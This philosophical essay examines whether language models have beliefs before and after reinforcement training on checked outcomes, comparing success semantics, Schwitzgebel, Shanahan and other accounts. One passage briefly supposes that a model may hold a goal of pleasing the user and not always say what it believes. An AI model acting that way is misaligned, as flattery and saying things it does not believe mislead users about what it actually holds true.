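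If the network's states are about the board, a base model can have content that isn't about text, so the reward stage cannot be the only source of such content. How far this example generalizes depends on how closely ordinary writing resembles a list of moves. Each listed move is part of the game rather than a report of it, and the moves so far completely determine the board. We therefore can't imagine a different board while keeping the text the same, which was the test for premise 2. We can imagine a different capital of Poland while keeping the text the same, because the text depends on what writers believe the capital is. When 95% of new documents still say "Warsaw", the most compact way to predict them is to record the writers' false belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pretraining to produce content about the world only in limited domains, and they point out that games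 have explicit rules and a fixed set of pieces and positions, which most writing lacks.

A representation can have content without being a belief. A belief should serve varying goals, but Othello-GPT uses its record of the board only to predict legal moves. Suppose developers rewarded the network for winning when prompted to win and for losing when prompted to lose. If the network used the same record for both kinds of play, the record would be much closer to a belief about the board. Pre-training would have produced the record and its content, and the reward would have added only the role that made it a belief. One can therefore accept the argument from pre-training for Othello and still hold that the reward stage turns representations the model already had into beliefs.

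Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how a base model might have varying goals without any reward. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, such as colour words matched with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, the model can often continue with a new colour. They suggest that the model works out the task from the examples, and that this temporarily favours patterns of activity that suit the task. The task involves colours, so its standard of success would too. However, the examples are text that somebody wrote, and if they contained a mistaken rule, a good predictor would follow it, because the model has no way to find out that the colour on the screen is wrong.

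### Same weights, different histories

On the historical reading of success, two models can have the same weights and still differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and one of their two imaginary cases is Swamp LLM, named after Swampman. Swamp LLM is an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained model. It would respond to every prompt just as the trained model does, but they hold that its states have no content, because nothing in the world helped to cause them and no learning process determined which of its outputs are successes and which are failures.

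In the other case, Lucky Pre-Training, a network is only pretrained but, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights as a model that also received human feedback. The lucky network's states have whatever content pretraining alone can provide, but they lack any content that the other model's identical states have because of the feedback.

In the refund example, the trained model and its lucky twin read the same task, enter the same internal state and write the same guard. On the historical reading, if the state occurs by mistake when no list can be empty, the trained model has a false belief. Its twin may, at most, have made a poor prediction of what programmers write.

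Such coincidences will never happen, but a milder version of the effect can occur in ordinary training. Suppose developers add low-rank adapters only to the later layers of a network. For a given prompt, the activity in the earlier layers is then exactly the same after training as before. What changes is how that activity affects the output, and why the network connects the two. On the historical reading, a pattern in the earlier layers can thus acquire new content even though the pattern itself is unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière can therefore answer Grindrod that a procedure that adds little to a model's abilities may still change the standard by which its states are correct.

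On the forward-looking reading, the twins have the same beliefs, because they would do the same things and succeed under the same conditions. The reward stage can still change what the model believes, but only to the extent that it changes what the model is disposed to do. Before training, the state led to a guard a quarter of the time, and now it does nine times out of ten. If something else had produced the same dispositions, the beliefs would be the same too. On a mixed theory, however, where desires depend on history and beliefs are derived from those desires, the twins could have different goals, and so different beliefs, despite behaving identically.

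No experiment on the twins could tell them apart, which counts against the historical reading. Schwitzgebel gives a practical argument of this kind in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He imagines two friends who act, feel and reason alike about some ugly trousers but have quite different internal structures. If we reserved "believes" for one and invented another word for the other, we would soon need a third word for what they have in common, and it would be the most useful of the three. Schwitzgebel's argument is about internal structure, but he also holds that a believer's causal history doesn't matter. A user who wants to know whether the refund program will crash can likewise rely on either twin.

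A defender of the historical reading can answer that the frog's history was meant to explain why catching a pellet is a failure, not what is useful to us. The frog's present dispositions do not explain this, since it snaps at pellets and flies alike. The forward-looking reading can explain failure without history only if there is a goal, such as "write a program that runs". Otherwise, it only describes what the model would do. History is therefore most needed for systems whose goals are unclear, which describes a base model better than an agent carrying out a clear instruction.

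### How much history, and how far it reaches

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that Swamp LLM would begin to acquire content quickly if developers fine-tuned it, because even a brief history of learning establishes functions. But there must be a lower limit on how brief that history can be. A single adjustment in the refund example can't distinguish the guard from a cheerful comment that occurs in the same two programs, so after one step the guard's usefulness explains the network's state no better than coincidence does. A hundred steps on varied tasks, some of which allow empty lists while others rule them out, could do more to establish a function than 10,000 steps on nearly identical tasks.

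The new function also has to last. Park and colleagues found attention heads that were important only briefly during GRPO. If training strengthens a state for 100 steps and then drops it for the next 300, the state's brief success explains little about the finished model.

On the historical reading, a model can fail to gain a belief from a task because it made no mistakes, which seems strange. If all eight refund programs contain the guard and pass, every advantage is zero and the task leaves the weights unchanged. The weights also stay the same when all eight programs fail, so success can't be what preserved the state. In evolution, by contrast, a population of frogs that caught nothing would die out. So on this reading, a base model that always writes the guard would gain no new content from this task, while a worse model that sometimes omits it would gain some. A defender of the historical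 reading could accept this, or look for the source of the content in pretraining.

Whether new content spreads beyond the rewarded tasks depends on what the tasks share. Yue and colleagues followed a model through training and found that, later on, it improved mainly on the problems it had practised. So even within competition mathematics, much of what training strengthens may be specific to the training problems.

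Improved behaviour can also spread to new subjects without content spreading too. Suppose that training on code strengthens a routine of checking a claim before relying on it, and the model then applies the routine to geography. The routine was selected for catching mistakes, and it can keep that function on a new subject, as a thermometer can correctly show a temperature it has never shown before. But the states it checks are still the ones formed in pretraining. If those states record what writers say about Poland, checking them against one another will still produce "Warsaw".

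The case for attributing beliefs on subjects other than code is stronger if the model has one general way of marking claims as true. The mark might then guide both which line of code the model writes and which city it names in answer to a geography question. If so, rewarding correct code would strengthen the connection between the mark and the model's actions on every subject. Experiments are needed to determine whether models have such a mark.

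### Looking for a mark of truth

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. Accuracy requires that the state be right about most claims on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires consistent answers when someone negates, combines or rephrases the claims. For example, a model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Uniformity requires that the same kind of state mark truth on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. The use condition requires that the state guide what the model does.

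They require accuracy because they think true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, which is close to success semantics. But none of the conditions mentions the model's history, so the twins would get the same verdict. One would test the base and trained models in the same way and compare the results. The reward stage could improve a model on any of the conditions, but the clearest effect should be on use, since training mainly changes which states affect the output.

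The existing tests are not yet good enough for this comparison. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that in any set of well-known facts, truth also coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

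This is the Warsaw problem again, and checked outcomes offer a way around it. A computer can generate thousands of new programs, run them and turn the results into sentences such as "this program prints 12". These sentences have known truth values, but nobody has an opinion about them or has put them online, so a probe that works on them can't be detecting popular belief. If the probe also worked on geography, and worked better after the reward stage than before, that would be good evidence that training on code had affected a general mark of truth.

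### Acting on what one represents

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, and that the open question is whether they have stable dispositions to act. They discuss Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. This is nearly Whyte's principle, but it explains what it takes to have a belief rather than what a belief is about. On this definition, a base model might have rich representations but no beliefs, because it does nothing that could satisfy a desire.

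In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models did not plan far ahead and had little power to affect the world. Two years later, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. They find it natural to explain this behaviour by the agents' beliefs about the code and their desire to meet the user's requirements. A reward stage that reinforces completed tasks trains this kind of behaviour directly, so on their account the stage matters more for action than for representation.

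Goldstein and Levinstein do not regard the question as settled, even for agents. Users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memories of the last. The agents' dispositions come from a mixture of pretraining, later training and the present instructions, and may not include a clear ranking of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. One possible answer is that each session is a separate agent, whose beliefs and desires last only as long as the session. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

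The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence. A finished model's weights no longer change, but its patterns of activity do, for example when an error message shows that a list was empty after all. On this view, the pattern that represents the list could be a belief, but the model's lasting knowledge that dividing by zero causes a crash could not, because it is stored in the weights. The reward may have strengthened both.

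Schwitzgebel puts even more weight on present dispositions, holding that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and feel as someone who believes it typically would. Because feelings and other conscious experiences count towards belief, a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Rewarding a model for passing tests gives no obvious reason to expect it to be conscious. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces the term "belief*" for the behaviour and reasoning alone. A model has a belief* if it consistently gives the same answer, relies on it where relevant, seldom contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and changes it only when given evidence.

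Models often failed this test when Schwitzgebel tried it in March 2025. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then counted through the elements and reached the correct answer, cobalt. Newer models are much more capable, so the example illustrates failure on the test rather than current performance.

On this account, the pass@k results support the reward stage. A base model that solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty has the ability, but it usually gives a different answer, so it has no belief* about the solution. If training raises this to nine attempts out of ten, the model may acquire the belief* even though it can solve no new problems. But training can also make a model's actions stop matching what it writes. After training, the first chess model of Kim and colleagues found the best move more often but usually ignored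 its own ratings, which made it harder to say what it believed* about the position.

### When the surroundings matter more than the training

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, gives the strongest defence of the view that later training changes nothing important. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares a language model on its own to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but doesn't know anything. In Shanahan's view, human feedback changes this very little. A base model asked to complete a sentence about a controversial politician might produce a compliment or an insult. After training, it might produce "a well-known politician", because it now predicts which likely words the raters would approve of. The effect is as if the developers had added the raters' own writing to the pretraining text.

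We can describe a verifier in the same way. The trained model predicts which likely programs would pass the tests, as if the developers had added many passing programs to the pretraining text. But whether a new program belongs in that collection depends on what happens when it runs, not on anyone's approval. So even if the two kinds of training are equivalent, facts about programs have helped to select the text. Hofweber and colleagues allow that pretraining on text selected for its truth could produce beliefs, so the equivalence does not show that the reward stage is unimportant.

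Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens" the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores the later stages of training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. This is a fair reply to anyone who rules out beliefs because of the training objective alone, but Shanahan also argues that a model on its own cannot check its words against anything. For Shanahan, nothing counts as a belief about our shared world without the ability to update it on evidence from that world.

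Shanahan thinks that talk of belief "would perhaps be less problematic" for a system that makes hypotheses about an image, checks them against the image, perhaps by asking a person, and learns not to repeat those that turn out false. This is close to training on checked outcomes. Training on executed code has the same structure, except that the computer running the code provides the check instead of the image.

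In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the question is how to use the word "belief", not whether some hidden fact makes it true. We ordinarily use the word when, for example, someone looks inside a pot to see whether it is full of water and acts on the result. A simple chatbot can't do this. The word becomes more fitting as developers add images, then tools such as web search and running code, and finally a body, real or simulated. How well it fits depends on what the whole system can find out while it works. The word therefore fits a coding agent that reads error messages better than it fits a simple chatbot, but it hardly fits a reasoning model that answers mathematical problems without tools any better, however many rewards that model has received.

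### Beliefs without meaningful words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the most negative conclusion, though it is about words and not directly about beliefs. They argue that what a word means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no suitable intentions. In their example, someone mistakes a cricket bat in a window for a flying bat and says that a bat is stuck there. Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. If a model produced the same sentence without meaning either kind of bat, nothing would determine what it had said. They extend the argument to unambiguous words because, they argue, sounds and marks have meaning only through conventions, and a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply.

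The argument that models lack the necessary intentions to communicate rests partly on how they are trained, so the reward stage could matter to it. An agent with beliefs and goals may also have intentions, and it would be circular to assume that it has none in order to show that it has no beliefs. But passing tests doesn't require an intention to communicate. The computer runs a program according to the rules of the programming language, whatever its author meant, so the reward can reinforce successful code even if no audience has to understand it. An agent that has to leave instructions for another agent, and fails if the other misunderstands them, would be a better candidate for having such an intention.

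A speaker can also have beliefs even if her words mean nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. She has many beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when she says them. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we could not learn what a model believes by taking its words at face value, but its internal states could still guide successful action.

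The following table applies these theories to the same model before and after the reward stage. The theories mostly concern pretraining, human feedback and agents in general, so many entries extend their conditions to a new case.

| Theory | Base model | After the reward stage | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success theory, historical | Content in limited domains at most | Beliefs where checked facts shaped states that serve varying goals | Why training kept the states |
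| Success theory, forward-looking | Few beliefs, for lack of goals | Beliefs where states serve varying goals | What the states would now do |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Open | Open, with use the likeliest gain | An accurate, coherent, uniform and used mark of truth |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Represents the world, but hardly acts | Open, with a better case for agents | Stable dispositions to act |
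| Schwitzgebel | Belief* only where answers are stable | Belief* on more subjects, unless words and actions diverge | Behaviour and reasoning, plus experience for full belief |
| Shanahan | No beliefs | Little change without tools or a body | What the whole system can find out |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless outputs | Meaningless outputs, unless training produces intentions | The speaker's intentions |

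Today's coding agents have both the training and the tools, so people who disagree about belief may agree about an agent for different reasons. One could separate these reasons by giving a base model the same tools and enough examples in its prompt to use them. If it ran its refund program, read the error message and added the guard, Shanahan would have nearly as much reason to speak of belief as with the trained agent. On the historical reading, there would be much less reason to do so, because no crash had ever changed the network.
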